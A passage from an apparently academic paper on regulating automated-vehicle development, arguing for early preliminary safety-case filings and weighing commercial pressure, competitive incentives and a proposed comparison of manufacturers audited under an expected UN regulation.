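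*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes a life cycle for automated vehicles in which the safety argument is based on requirements and developed during design. A regulator could encourage this by asking developers to file a preliminary safety case before they collect their main training data. The regulator could then compare it with the final version to see which hazards the team identified early and which it added later. The filing date would also prevent developers from backdating the analysis.

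This remedy has drawbacks. Some developers would file something vague to avoid committing themselves. Regulators would have to read safety cases for many projects that never reach the market, and a small company might commit itself too early to a design it should have dropped. A short filing of a few pages would limit these problems while still fixing the date.

### Commercial pressure

Rules that only partly secure early safety work may still be better than no rules, because otherwise the timing of that work would depend on commercial pressure. The IBM developers described earlier acted on risks to their product's legal compliance even when they put off other controls. A legal duty to protect pedestrians makes harm to them a compliance problem too, so developers are more likely to deal with it before a deadline.

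A rule can also keep companies from gaining an advantage by skipping early safety work. Suppose two companies want the same contract for driverless buses, and one spends six months on hazard analysis while the other starts collecting data at once. The second may win the contract before anyone knows which bus is safer. If both have to do the analysis, neither is put at a disadvantage by it. This works only if the authority enforces the rule equally and the companies cannot move to a place without one.

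Companies have other reasons to start early, including lawsuits, recalls and their reputation. Cruise built a safety department without any federal standard for self-driving systems, while Uber's self-driving group had no such department until a pedestrian died. This difference between two companies in the same country supports premise 5, but only where the law leaves the choice to companies, and it is weak evidence of what a binding rule would do.

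The UN regulation should make a better test possible. If it takes effect in early 2027 as expected, manufacturers that seek approval under it will face audits of their development process, and those that sell only in the United States will not. Researchers could compare when each group does its first hazard analysis and when it starts collecting training data, in projects from before and after the change. If the audited manufacturers all moved the hazard analysis ahead of data collection and the others did not, regulation would matter more than premise 5 implies. Companies that sell in both markets would complicate the comparison, because they may use one process everywhere.
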